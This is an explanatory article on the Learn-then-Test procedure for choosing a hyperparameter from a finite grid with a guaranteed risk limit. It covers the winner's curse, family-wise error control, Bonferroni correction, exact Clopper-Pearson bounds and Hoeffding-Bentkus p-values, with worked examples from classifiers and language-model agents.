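# Learn-then-Test: choosing a hyperparameter from a finite grid with a guaranteed error limit

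## Why is picking the setting with the lowest held-out error not enough?

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a statistical procedure for choosing how to run a trained machine-learning model. The procedure tests each setting in a finite list on labelled examples that the model did not see in training. It returns those it finds to have a true error rate below a limit the user chose, with a stated probability of being wrong. Most people who deploy models instead try every setting on the held-out examples and keep the one with the fewest errors, but this gives no guarantee about the error rate they will get afterwards.

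Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it. Hyperparameters are the choices that training leaves open. For example, a classifier that reads X-rays may answer only when its confidence passes a chosen threshold and otherwise hand the image to a doctor. Other examples are a language model's decoding temperature, which governs how random its choice of words is, and the wording of its prompt. Changing these requires no retraining, so trying a few dozen values takes little compute. The choice can matter a good deal. In *ThinkJev* (2026), Learn-then-Test picked a threshold for the language model Qwen3.5-27B at a 5% error limit. With that threshold, the system answered 24.5% of test decisions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong.

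A candidate setting is one hyperparameter value, or one combination of values, such as a particular prompt at a particular temperature. The grid is the finite list of N candidates, which the user must fix before looking at the labels that will be used to test them. A loss is the score for a single case, here usually 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk R(λ) of a setting λ is its average loss over the whole population of cases the model will be used on. When the loss is always 0 or 1 in this way, the risk is the true error rate.

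The user cannot observe the risk directly, because most of the population consists of future cases. Instead, the user has a calibration set of n labelled cases drawn independently from the same population. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give 500 as an example of a moderate size. Because the model was not trained on these cases, its score on them is a fair measure of any single setting chosen beforehand.

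The user also chooses two numbers. The risk limit α is the highest risk the user will accept. The failure probability δ is the highest acceptable probability that the procedure certifies a setting whose true risk is above α. For example, a user with 200 calibration cases might set both α and δ to 5%. The first 5% limits mistakes on future cases, and the second limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads the procedure to certify a setting that is too risky.

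### Twenty equally bad settings

Suppose a grid holds 20 settings, each with a true error rate of 10%, and the user tests each setting on its own 100 fresh cases. A setting typically makes about 10 errors, but the count varies by chance. Under the binomial distribution, any given setting has a probability of about 0.058 of making 5 or fewer.

A single setting named in advance would show 5 errors or fewer with probability only 0.0576. But the user tests all 20 settings and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The probability that at least one of them shows 5 errors or fewer is 1 − (1 − 0.0576)^20, or about 0.69, and the selected setting shows 4.8 errors on average. So the user will usually deploy a setting that appears to have an error rate of about 5% but actually errs twice as often.

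Each of the 20 scores is an unbiased estimate of its own setting's risk. Picking the lowest score introduces bias, because a low error count can come from low risk or from an easy draw of cases. When the settings have equal risk, the draw alone determines which one is picked. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

More data reduces the effect. If each of the 20 settings is tested on 200 cases, the probability that the lowest observed error rate is 5% or less falls to about 0.15, which is still three times the failure probability our user was willing to accept. The problem is much worse for settings that barely exceed the limit. A setting with a true error rate of 6% has about a one-in-three chance of making 10 errors or fewer in 200 cases, and at least one of 20 such settings will almost certainly do so.

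Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, give a rule of thumb for the size of the illusion. When N settings have identical risk and the user scores each on n cases, the winner looks better than it is by roughly

σ √(2 ln N / n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single case (0.3 for a 10% error rate). For 20 settings and 100 cases this comes to 7.3 percentage points. The exact figure is 5.2, since the approximation runs high when the grid is small. Its shape is the useful part. Halving the illusion takes four times as many cases, while going from 20 candidates to 400 increases it by only about 40%.

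This assumes that the 20 scores are independent, which is why each setting got its own cases. In practice, users usually score every setting on the same calibration set. The scores then tend to rise and fall together, because a case that one prompt gets wrong is often one that the others get wrong too. If all 20 settings erred on exactly the same cases, picking the best would be no different from testing a single setting, and the probability would drop from 0.69 to 0.058. For most real grids, the probability is somewhere between these two values.

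### How large the effect is in practice

How far the winner's selection score understates its true error depends heavily on the setup. Li and Long had two language models sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories under 64 prompt recipes, all scored on the same 64 queries. The winning recipe's error on fresh queries exceeded its selection score by an average of 2.3 points for one model and 2.8 for the other, and by at least 7 points in the worst 5% of draws. Their theoretical upper bound on the average was 18 points. They attribute the difference between the bound and the observed averages to the shared queries and to real differences between recipes. For one of the models, true error rates ranged from 9% to 37%, so the worst recipes had no realistic chance of winning by luck.

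In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found an even smaller effect in their own software, which automatically searches for a good model for tabular data and had been choosing the winner on the test set. At the largest search budget, choosing on the test set added 0.27 accuracy points on average, while the noise formula gives 1.30. The two quantities are defined slightly differently, so the fivefold difference is approximate. The gain was zero on two thirds of the datasets and 3.25 points on one.

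The winning score can still be too optimistic when all candidates are scored on the same data. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions, producing four versions per round. A new version is kept if it beats the current one on a small selection set, which is reused in every round. In their pre-registered study, the final selection score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

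The size of a gain on the selection data therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether anything really improved. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillOpt, a program that edits a file of written instructions and accepts an edit only if the selection score goes up. After 20 evaluations on 50 mathematics problems, SkillOpt reported a gain of 6.0 points, but the gain on the test problems was only 0.4. In a simulation where no edit helped, the median best-of-20 gain was 6.2 points. A different optimiser in the same study also reported a gain of 6.0 points, but from only three candidates on 100 problems. That gain was larger than in 95% of the noise simulation's runs, and most of it remained on test data.

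Public rankings have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a simulation in which testing ten private versions raised the best score by about 100 points. It also reports an experiment on the live site, where submitting several versions could raise the best score even when the models were identical.

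Someone with a risk limit needs to know how often the chosen setting breaks it, rather than how much the lowest held-out error understates the true error on average. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reports this frequency over 100 random splits of the data. With 12 settings of an image classifier and a risk limit of 20%, picking the setting with the lowest held-out error broke the limit in 53% of runs. Learn-then-Test, which the user had allowed to break the limit in up to 20% of runs, did so in 3%. With 256 settings of a scheduler for a wireless network and a limit on average delay, the two methods broke the limit in 66% and 0% of runs, respectively.

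The 53% failure rate shows that the lowest-error rule can fail badly, but not how often it fails in a typical project. In the one run that Farzaneh and Simeone print in full, with 10,000 calibration cases, the best settings had error rates near 16%, and both rules would have picked the same one. A failure rate above one half must come from far smaller calibration sets or from noisy evaluation batches, and the monograph does not give their size.

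### What the guarantee says

The usual remedy for the winner's curse is to score the winner again on a second labelled set that had no role in the choice. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends this for prompts, on the grounds that choosing among prompts resembles tuning any other hyperparameter. Rescoring removes the bias but not the noise. When Hu and Tang measured gains on 64 items that the loop had never used, the estimates were right on average, but single ones were still off by about 6 points. Also, if the winner's error is above the limit on the second set, the user will be tempted to try the runner-up on the same set, and then the third, which would make that set part of the selection too.

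Learn-then-Test aims at a statement that already allows for both the noise and the selection. Write λ̂ for the setting the procedure chooses. The guarantee is

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The risk of any fixed setting is a fixed but unknown number. The calibration set is random, because another draw from the population would have contained other cases. The chosen setting λ̂ depends on the calibration set, so λ̂ and its risk R(λ̂) are random too. If a thousand users each drew their own 200 cases and ran the procedure with both α and δ at 5%, we should expect no more than about 50 of them to deploy a setting with a true error rate above 5%. Each user's setting either meets the limit or doesn't, and the user can't tell which from the 95% guarantee, because it describes how often the procedure succeeds across calibration sets.

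The guarantee therefore allows occasional breaches of the limit. In *ThinkJev*, one threshold certified for a 10% limit had an error rate of 10.5% on the test data. The uncertainty interval ran from 9.5% to 11.7%, so the true rate may have been above or below the limit.

The procedure may also certify no setting at all. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for this because some models have no setting that is good enough. In their theorem, an empty result counts as a success because no chosen setting exceeds the error limit, but it leaves the user with nothing to deploy.

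The guarantee is that the chosen setting meets the error limit, not that it is the best setting. When all 20 settings have a 10% error rate, any pick is a best pick, but its error rate is still twice the 5% limit. Conversely, a procedure may certify a setting with a risk of 4% and miss one with a risk of 2%, and the guarantee still holds. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this distinction for randomized experiments. The loss from choosing an option worse than the best available depends only on which option is chosen, not on how wrong the estimate of its value was. Picking the best observed score is therefore often a sensible way to search, but it is a mistake to treat that score as evidence that the winner meets a requirement.

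### Three ideas from hypothesis testing

Hypothesis testing provides such evidence. Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate it with an online shop that wants to know whether a new button colour raises sales. The shop starts from the sceptical claim that the new colour does not help, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the sales data contradict it strongly enough.

A p-value measures how strongly the data contradict the null hypothesis. Its defining property is that, if the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is at or below any level u with probability at most u. For example, if a shop adopts a change only when its p-value is 0.01 or less, it has at most a 1% chance of adopting any given useless change. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because its calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true.

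Suppose the shop tests 50 useless changes, each at the 0.01 level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one change is approved is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.395. This probability of at least one false approval among all the tests is called the family-wise error rate. It grows with the number of tests because each test is another chance for a lucky result, which is also why the best of 20 settings looks good.

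Learn-then-Test applies these ideas to the grid. For each candidate setting λ, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the limit, R(λ) > α. Rejecting that hypothesis certifies the setting. Each setting is therefore presumed unacceptable until the data show otherwise, so a setting with too little data stays uncertified even if its observed error rate is below α.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of certifying at least one setting whose risk exceeds the limit. The procedure keeps this probability at or below δ by making each test stricter or by restricting the order of the tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting meets the limit, so the user may choose any of them, based on cost, speed or even the lowest calibration error. The calibration error of a setting chosen for having the lowest one will still tend to be below its true risk, but the guarantee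 does not depend on that estimate.

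## How does Learn-then-Test turn a grid into a certified choice?

Angelopoulos and colleagues posted Learn-then-Test as a preprint in 2021 and published it in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025. "Learn" refers to training, which is finished before the procedure starts. "Test" refers to what the user then does with the calibration set:

1. Fix a grid of N candidate settings.
2. For each candidate λ, state the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit, R(λ) > α.
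3. Run every candidate on the calibration set and compute a p-value from its losses.
4. Apply a rule that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of δ/N or less. The candidates whose null hypotheses the rule rejects form the certified set.
5. Deploy any member of the certified set.

Suppose our user has 200 calibration cases, sets both α and δ to 5%, and is choosing among five prompts that make 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 errors. Each prompt's p-value is the probability that a setting with a true error rate of exactly 5% would make that many errors or fewer in 200 cases. The p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.026, 0.124 and 0.455. With five candidates, the Bonferroni level is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the first two prompts pass. All five had observed error rates below 5%, and the prompt with 4 errors would have passed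 if it had been the only candidate. If the prompt with 3 errors is much shorter than the one with 2, the user may deploy the shorter one to save money.

### The grid and the p-values

The grid can come from almost any source. In the conference tutorial *From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh (2025) lets any search method propose the candidates, including Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. But the search must not use the calibration labels. If a candidate is on the grid because it made few errors on the calibration set, a low error count there is no longer surprising, and its p-value will be too small.

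The p-value in step 3 has to be valid for the actual number of cases, without assumptions about how the losses are distributed. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, the binomial calculation above does this exactly. For other losses between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of wrong labels on an image, Farzaneh and Simeone use Hoeffding's inequality. It states that the average of n independent losses falls t or more below its expected value with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Write R̂ for the average loss on the calibration set. If the true risk is above α, then an average of R̂ < α lies more than α − R̂ below the true risk, so

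p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

is a valid p-value. When R̂ is at or above α, the p-value is simply 1. The exponent contains both the number of cases and the square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many cases to reach the same p-value.

### Why the user may pick any certified setting

The main theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues is about the whole certified set at once. If the p-values are valid and the rule in step 4 controls the family-wise error rate at δ, then

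P( R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in the certified set ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A candidate is bad if its risk exceeds α. The bad candidates are unknown, but the grid and the population determine them before anyone draws the calibration set. The null hypothesis is true for a bad candidate, so certifying one means rejecting a true null hypothesis. The rule in step 4 rejects one or more true null hypotheses with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified set contains no bad candidate, which proves the theorem.

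Angelopoulos and colleagues call the result straightforward. The statistical work is to find valid p-values and a rule that controls the error rate without rejecting too few hypotheses. Bonferroni controls the error rate because there are at most N bad candidates and each passes with probability at most δ/N.

The theorem also explains why the user doesn't need a second dataset to choose within the certified set. Let λ̂ be the chosen setting. It can exceed the limit only if the certified set contains a bad candidate, so

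P( R(λ̂) > α ) ≤ P( the certified set contains a bad candidate ) ≤ δ.

The guarantee holds however the user chooses among the certified settings. Even someone who knew all the true risks and deliberately deployed the worst certified setting would break the limit with probability at most δ. A user can therefore reuse the same 200 cases to find the cheapest or fastest certified setting without weakening the guarantee. In a task where a model attaches several labels to each photograph, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the lowest certified confidence threshold, because the model then outputs the most labels and misses the fewest correct ones.

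The choice is limited to settings that passed their tests. If thresholds of 0.80 and 0.82 are certified, 0.81 is not certified unless it was also on the grid and passed its own test.

The guarantee also depends on which error rate step 4 controls. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a looser version that controls the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of bad settings in the certified set. This usually certifies more candidates when the grid is large. But a set of 20 certified settings could then routinely include a bad one, and the user might pick it, perhaps because it uses the fewest resources. The family-wise error rate is therefore a better fit for someone who will deploy a single setting.

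### When no setting passes

If the certified set is empty, either every candidate exceeds the limit, or some meet it but the calibration set is too small to show this. The procedure does not distinguish between these cases. In the five-prompt example, if the best prompt had made 4 errors, an observed error rate of 2%, no prompt would have passed, even though that prompt may well be good enough.

Farzaneh and Simeone warn that a guarantee based on p-values holds only if the user fixed δ before seeing the data. Raising δ from 5% to 15% after seeing the results would lift the Bonferroni level to 0.03 and let the prompt with 4 errors through, but the guarantee would no longer hold. The user can instead collect a new and larger calibration set, improve the model, or keep a person in charge of the task.

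With δ set to 5%, at most 5% of all runs of the procedure will certify a setting that breaks the limit, and that total includes runs that certify nothing. If every candidate on the grid is bad, at most 5% of runs will certify anything, but every setting certified in those runs will break the limit. A user with a certified setting therefore cannot conclude that it meets the limit with 95% probability, because that also depends on how likely the grid was to contain good settings.

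### What earlier methods required

Earlier in 2021, several of the researchers who developed Learn-then-Test had introduced risk-controlling prediction sets, which also use a calibration set to control risk. They apply to models that output a set of possible answers, such as all the diseases whose score exceeds a threshold. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, this and related methods required the setting to be a single number and the risk to be monotone in it, meaning that moving the number in one direction never increases the risk.

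Missed diagnoses fit this description because lowering the threshold adds diseases to the list and never removes any, so the probability of leaving out the right one cannot increase. The thresholds whose risk exceeds the limit therefore all lie above a single cutoff. The user can start at the lowest, most cautious threshold and raise it until an upper bound on the risk reaches the limit, without correcting for the number of thresholds tried.

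Many useful risks are not monotone. Suppose a model gives a photograph a wrong label with confidence 0.9 and a correct one with confidence 0.7. At a threshold of 0.6, half of the labels shown are wrong, and at 0.8 all of them are. Averaged over many photographs, the fraction of wrong labels will usually fall as the threshold rises, but this is not guaranteed. Requiring the hyperparameter to be a single number is just as restrictive, because two interacting thresholds have no natural order from cautious to risky, and neither do ten differently worded prompts.

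Learn-then-Test needs only a valid p-value for each candidate. The candidates can be numbers, combinations of numbers or unrelated pieces of text, and the risk can rise and fall across the grid in any way. *Risk Control*, a documentation page for the open-source software library MAPIE, lists risk-controlling prediction sets for monotone risks and Learn-then-Test for a wider range of risks.

A user can also avoid the monotone requirement by computing an upper bound that holds for all settings simultaneously and keeping every setting whose bound is below α. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived such a bound for the fraction of wrong labels and found it very conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 cases. They suggest that it performs poorly because accurately bounding the error at every setting is harder than finding some settings that meet the limit, which is all the user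 needs.

### Twelve classifiers of clothing

Farzaneh and Simeone applied the procedure to Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten categories. Their classifier reduces each picture to a few numbers, called principal components, and then applies logistic regression. Each candidate setting combines a number of components (5, 20 or 80) with one of four values of C, which controls how closely the regression fits its training data. Changing either one requires retraining, so they trained all 12 models once, on separate data, and kept them fixed. They set both the risk limit and the failure probability to 20%.

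They print one run in full, with 10,000 calibration cases:

| Components | Observed error for C = 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 10 | P-values | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.7%, 29.6%, 29.6%, 29.6% | all 1 | none |
| 20 | 20.2%, 20.1%, 20.1%, 20.1% | all 1 | none |
| 80 | 16.3%, 16.2%, 16.1%, 16.1% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³, 1.8 × 10⁻¹³, 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | all four |

With 12 candidates, the Bonferroni level is 0.2/12, or about 0.017. Solving the Hoeffding formula for R̂ at this level gives a maximum passing error rate of about 18.6%. The four settings with 80 components pass easily. The settings with 20 components fail, with observed error rates just above 20%. Even a rate of 19% would fail the Hoeffding test, with a p-value of 0.14. The exact binomial calculation is less strict and would put the cut-off near 19.1%. Of the four certified settings, Farzaneh and Simeone deploy the one with the lowest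 observed error, which has C = 2.

This table is hard to reconcile with the failure rates over 100 random splits of the data, which were 53% for picking the setting with the lowest observed error and 3% for Learn-then-Test.

In this experiment, ties aside, Learn-then-Test either chooses the same setting as the lowest-error rule or chooses none. The Hoeffding p-value falls as the observed error falls, and Bonferroni tests all 12 candidates at the same level. If any candidate passes, the one with the lowest observed error passes too, and Farzaneh and Simeone's final step then deploys it. Assuming that both methods faced the same 100 divisions, the difference between the 53% and 3% failure rates must come from at least 50 runs in which the certified set was empty and Learn-then-Test avoided a failure by making no choice.

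With a calibration set of 10,000 cases, Learn-then-Test would almost never certify no setting at all. The models with 80 components have a true error rate near 16.2%, and they would fail the test only if their measured error exceeded 18.6%, which is over six standard errors away. For half of the runs to certify nothing, the calibration sets would have to hold about 1,400 cases or fewer. Even then, the lowest-error rule would nearly always pick a model with 80 components, which meets the limit. Sampling noise would confuse an error rate of 16% with one of 20% in half of all runs only if the calibration sets held a few dozen cases at most. But with fewer than 52 cases, the Hoeffding test cannot certify even a setting that makes no errors, so Learn-then-Test would have broken the limit in 0% of runs instead of 3%.

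A small calibration set therefore probably doesn't explain both figures. The way the chosen settings were scored may explain the rest. A caption in the monograph mentions "many random batches" from the evaluation data, and in a small batch, a model with a true error rate of 16% will often have an observed error rate above 20%. Counting such batches as failures would mix evaluation noise with real breaches of the limit. The monograph doesn't give the sizes of the calibration sets or the batches, so the cause remains uncertain.

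### Several limits at once

Users often have more than one requirement. A system might have to keep its error rate below 5% and pass no more than 30% of cases to a person. Learn-then-Test handles this by changing the null hypothesis to "this setting breaks at least one of the limits". The user computes a p-value for each limit and takes the largest as the setting's p-value.

The largest p-value is itself a valid p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the setting breaks some limit, and the p-value for that limit is at or below u with probability at most u. The largest p-value is at least as big, so it also falls at or below u with probability at most u. This holds however the p-values depend on each other, which matters because the user computes them all from the same cases. The user also need not divide δ among the limits, and the correction for N candidates doesn't depend on the number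 of limits. Adding a limit can still shrink the certified set, and never enlarges it, because a setting must pass every test.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this rule to a system that finds objects in photographs, outlines them and names them. The system had three thresholds, which gave a grid of 6,250 combinations, and three risks, one for each task. In choosing among the certified combinations, they put short lists of possible names first and the other two tasks second. Because of this order, the risk for naming ended up close to its limit, while the other two stayed well below theirs.

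In another experiment, one threshold flagged unfamiliar images and a second controlled how many classes the model listed for the rest. With δ at 10% and a more elaborate testing rule than Bonferroni, the chosen pair of thresholds broke at least one of the two limits in 10% of random splits. A user with an efficient testing rule should therefore expect failures at about the stated rate.

A more recent application is to language-model agents, which repeatedly reason, take an action and see the result. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) studies agents that run a small model on a local device and can call a larger one in the cloud. These agents use two thresholds. The first stops the small model's reasoning once a probe of its internal activity indicates that it has settled on an action. The second sends the step to the cloud model if the small model assigns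 low probability to its own action. The thresholds interact because long reasoning can make the small model overconfident in a poor action, and then too few steps are sent to the cloud model.

The user sets a minimum average reward and a maximum average share of steps sent to the cloud, here 70%. Each task earns a reward of 1 if completed and 0 otherwise. The reward p-value comes from the binomial distribution and the cloud p-value from Hoeffding's inequality. Farzaneh and Simeone run each pair of thresholds separately on the calibration tasks because a different action early in a task changes the rest of it. They deploy the certified pair that uses the fewest reasoning tokens, the word fragments a model generates as it reasons.

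On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two passages of text, the floor was 22% and the grid had 20 pairs. With δ at 10%, each pair needed a p-value of at most 0.005 on about 187 calibration questions. By the study's formulas, this takes at least 57 correct answers, or about 30%, and an observed cloud share of at most 58%. A pair that answers 35% of questions correctly but sends 65% of steps to the cloud easily passes the reward test. It still fails overall, even though both observed averages meet their limits, because a pair's p-value is the larger of its two and its cloud p-value is about 0.39.

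One version of the agent in the study lets the small model reason at full length and tests only the reward floor. On a set of Python programming problems, this version sent more than 70% of steps to the cloud on average. The version with both tests met the floor and the cap on average, and used 64% fewer reasoning tokens. The two versions also differ in how long they reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second test. Farzaneh and Simeone report averages over 50 random splits, which can meet both limits even if many individual splits break one. Checking the 10% failure probability would require counting those splits.

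When no pair passes, the agent falls back on full-length reasoning with no cloud calls. This never exceeds the cloud cap, but it doesn't guarantee the reward floor. On HotpotQA and a simulated household-robot task, this fallback's average reward was below the floor. If the certified set is often empty, the agent will miss the floor more often than the stated 10%, because the theorem covers only settings that pass the tests.

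## How is an exact upper bound computed from a held-out error count?

The binomial calculation that gave the five prompts their p-values can also give an upper bound on each prompt's true error rate. Comparing this bound with the risk limit always leads to the same decision as the p-value.

### From an error count to a bound

Take a setting with risk R that the user fixed before looking at the calibration labels. If the loss is always 0 or 1, each of the n calibration cases is an error with probability R. The cases are independent, so the number of errors k follows a binomial distribution. For a setting with risk θ, the probability of k or fewer errors is

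F(k; n, θ) = Σ (n choose i) θ^i (1 − θ)^(n−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

The number of cases, n, has to be fixed in advance. If the user counts errors only among the cases that the model answers, n is random too, and the argument needs an extra step.

Suppose the user sees 4 errors in 200 cases and wants to know how high the risk could plausibly be. A setting with a 3% risk would make 4 or fewer errors 28% of the time, so 3% is quite plausible. At 4% the probability is 9.5%, and at 5% it is 2.6%. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U is the risk at which this probability has fallen to exactly δ:

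F(k; n, U) = δ.

The exact upper bound is the true error rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer equals δ. With δ at 5%, the bound for 4 errors in 200 cases is 4.52%. If every case is an error, no rate meets this condition and the bound is 100%.

The bound is too low only when the held-out error count is unusually low for the true risk R. F falls as θ rises, so U is below R only if the observed k satisfies F(k; n, R) < δ. Let c be the largest count that satisfies this inequality. The bound then fails only when the setting makes c or fewer errors, which happens with probability F(c; n, R) < δ. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) therefore states the guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − δ.

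*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced the method, which gives both a lower and an upper limit for a proportion. The paper also supplied charts for reading off the limits and planning sample sizes. Learn-then-Test uses only the upper limit, so it can assign all of δ to that side. Many programs instead report a two-sided 95% interval by default, with 2.5% on each side. For 4 errors in 200 cases, the upper end of that interval is 5.04%, so a user who relied on it would reject a setting that the one-sided bound certifies.

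With no errors, the sum has only one term. The equation becomes (1 − U)^n = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With no errors in 200 held-out cases and δ at 5%, the exact upper bound on the error rate is 1.49%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For other counts, most statistical software can compute the bound from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. To see the connection, give each of the n cases a random number drawn uniformly from that interval, and call the case an error if its number is at or below θ. Each case is then an error with probability θ, as required. There are k or fewer errors exactly when the (k+1)th smallest number is above θ. That number has a Beta(k+1, n−k) distribution, so F(k; n, θ) is the probability that a Beta(k+1, n−k) variable exceeds θ. Setting this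 probability to δ gives

U = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k+1, n−k).

In the same picture, F falls as θ rises because raising θ can turn correct answers into errors but never the reverse.

### Why the bound and the p-value agree

The exact p-value from the five-prompt example is this same binomial probability at a risk of α:

p = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ) = F(k; n, α).

The null hypothesis covers every risk above α, but a single calculation at α is enough. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that a higher risk makes a low error count less likely, so the probability of an error count this low at risk α is an upper bound on that probability for any higher risk.

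The test "p ≤ δ" is the same as the test "U ≤ α". By definition, F(k; n, U) = δ. Since F falls as the risk rises, α is at or above U exactly when F(k; n, α) is at or below δ. The user can therefore report whichever number is more convenient. With a limit of 5% and 200 cases, the two numbers are:

| Errors | P-value at a 5% limit | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000035 | 1.49% |
| 1 | 0.00040 | 2.35% |
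| 2 | 0.0023 | 3.11% |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 3.83% |
| 4 | 0.026 | 4.52% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 5.18% |

A single candidate passes with at most 4 errors. Park and colleagues write the test as a largest allowed error count, which the user can compute before running anything. A user who divides δ across a grid must compute each bound at the resulting smaller level. In the five-prompt example, that level was 0.01, so the largest allowed count was 3.

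### What "exact" means

The bound is called "exact" because its calculation uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. Its failure probability need not equal δ. Error counts are whole numbers, so this probability changes in jumps and is usually well below δ.

The coverage of an upper bound is the probability that it is at or above the true value. The Clopper–Pearson bound's coverage is at least 1 − δ and can be higher, although Basu (2026) writes in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* that it equals 1 − δ and is "not merely" at least that. In the running example, if the true risk is 5%, the bound is too low only when the setting makes 4 or fewer errors. This happens 2.6% of the time, so the coverage is 97.4%. If the true risk is 1%, the coverage is 100%, because even an error-free calibration set gives a bound of 1.49%. The coverage is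 close to 95% only when the true risk is just above one of the possible bounds, such as 4.52%.

Because the exact bound is cautious, a good setting needs a lower error count to pass. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the choice as a trade-off and notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never drops below the stated level. One popular compromise, the mid-P value, counts only half the probability of the observed count. For 5 errors in 200 cases, this lowers the p-value from 0.062 to 0.044, and the setting passes. But a setting with a risk just above 5% makes 5 or fewer errors about 6.2% of the time, so it would pass more often than the user agreed to.

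The normal approximation is much riskier. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a p-value based on the central limit theorem for losses that have no upper limit, such as a delay in milliseconds, and state that it is valid only as the calibration set grows without bound. For 2 errors in 200 cases, the formula gives a p-value of about seven in a billion, while the true probability is 0.0023. The approximation estimates the spread of the losses from the calibration set, so a setting that makes few errors by luck also appears to have very little spread. At δ = 5%, it would let a setting pass with 6 errors. A setting with a risk just above 5% makes 6 or fewer errors 12.4% of the time, so the real failure probability is about two and a half times the stated 5%.

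### Losses between 0 and 1

The binomial distribution does not apply when a single case can be partly wrong. For example, if the loss is the fraction of wrong labels on a photograph, 200 photographs might have a total loss of 2.3. Other formulas give valid p-values for such losses by replacing the unknown tail probability with an upper bound. This works because any number that is never smaller than a valid p-value is also valid.

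Hoeffding's inequality, from the previous section, is the simplest of these formulas. A tighter version, also due to Hoeffding, uses the relative entropy between the observed average loss R̂ and the limit α:

p = exp(−n h(R̂, α)), where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This holds when R̂ is below α, and otherwise p is 1. The proof bounds the average of exp(−ηL), where L is the loss and η is a positive number. Among losses between 0 and 1 with the same average, one that is always 0 or 1 makes this quantity largest, so a bound derived for right-or-wrong losses also covers partial losses.

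A third inequality, due to Bentkus, compares the total loss with a binomial count directly. It multiplies the binomial tail by e, about 2.72, to cover partial losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues take the smaller of the relative-entropy and Bentkus values, and this is the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value that they use in Learn-then-Test:

p = min( exp(−n h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P( Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉ ) ).

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round the total loss up to a whole number. Taking the minimum of the two p-values is safe here because both formulas are upper bounds on the same tail probability, so the smaller one is also an upper bound. Taking the minimum of two p-values is normally not allowed, because it gives the user two chances of a lucky result.

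The formulas give very different results for 2 errors in 200 cases:

| Method | P-value for 2 errors | Most errors that pass at δ = 5% | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.0023 | 4 | 0 or 1 only |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.0064 | 3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Relative entropy | 0.0071 | 3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Hoeffding | 0.53 | none | anything from 0 to 1 |

Hoeffding's simpler formula cannot certify a 5% limit at this sample size. Even with no errors, its p-value is exp(−1), or 0.37. The corresponding upper bound is always 8.7 percentage points above the observed error rate. Certifying a 5% limit would take 600 error-free cases, compared with 59 for the exact test. The formula is weak because it depends only on the range of the loss, which is in effect equivalent to assuming the largest possible variance. That variance is 0.25 and occurs when a setting is wrong half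 the time, whereas the variance at a 5% error rate is 0.0475.

Even a small gap between the exact and Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values can decide whether a prompt passes. The prompt with 3 errors passed the exact test at a level of 0.01, but it would have failed with its Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value of 0.025. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), which combined the two inequalities, recommends the exact binomial bound when every loss is 0 or 1. For partial losses, both parts of the formula are useful. With a total loss of 2.3, the Bentkus part rounds the total up to 3 and gives 0.025, while the relative-entropy part gives 0.011.

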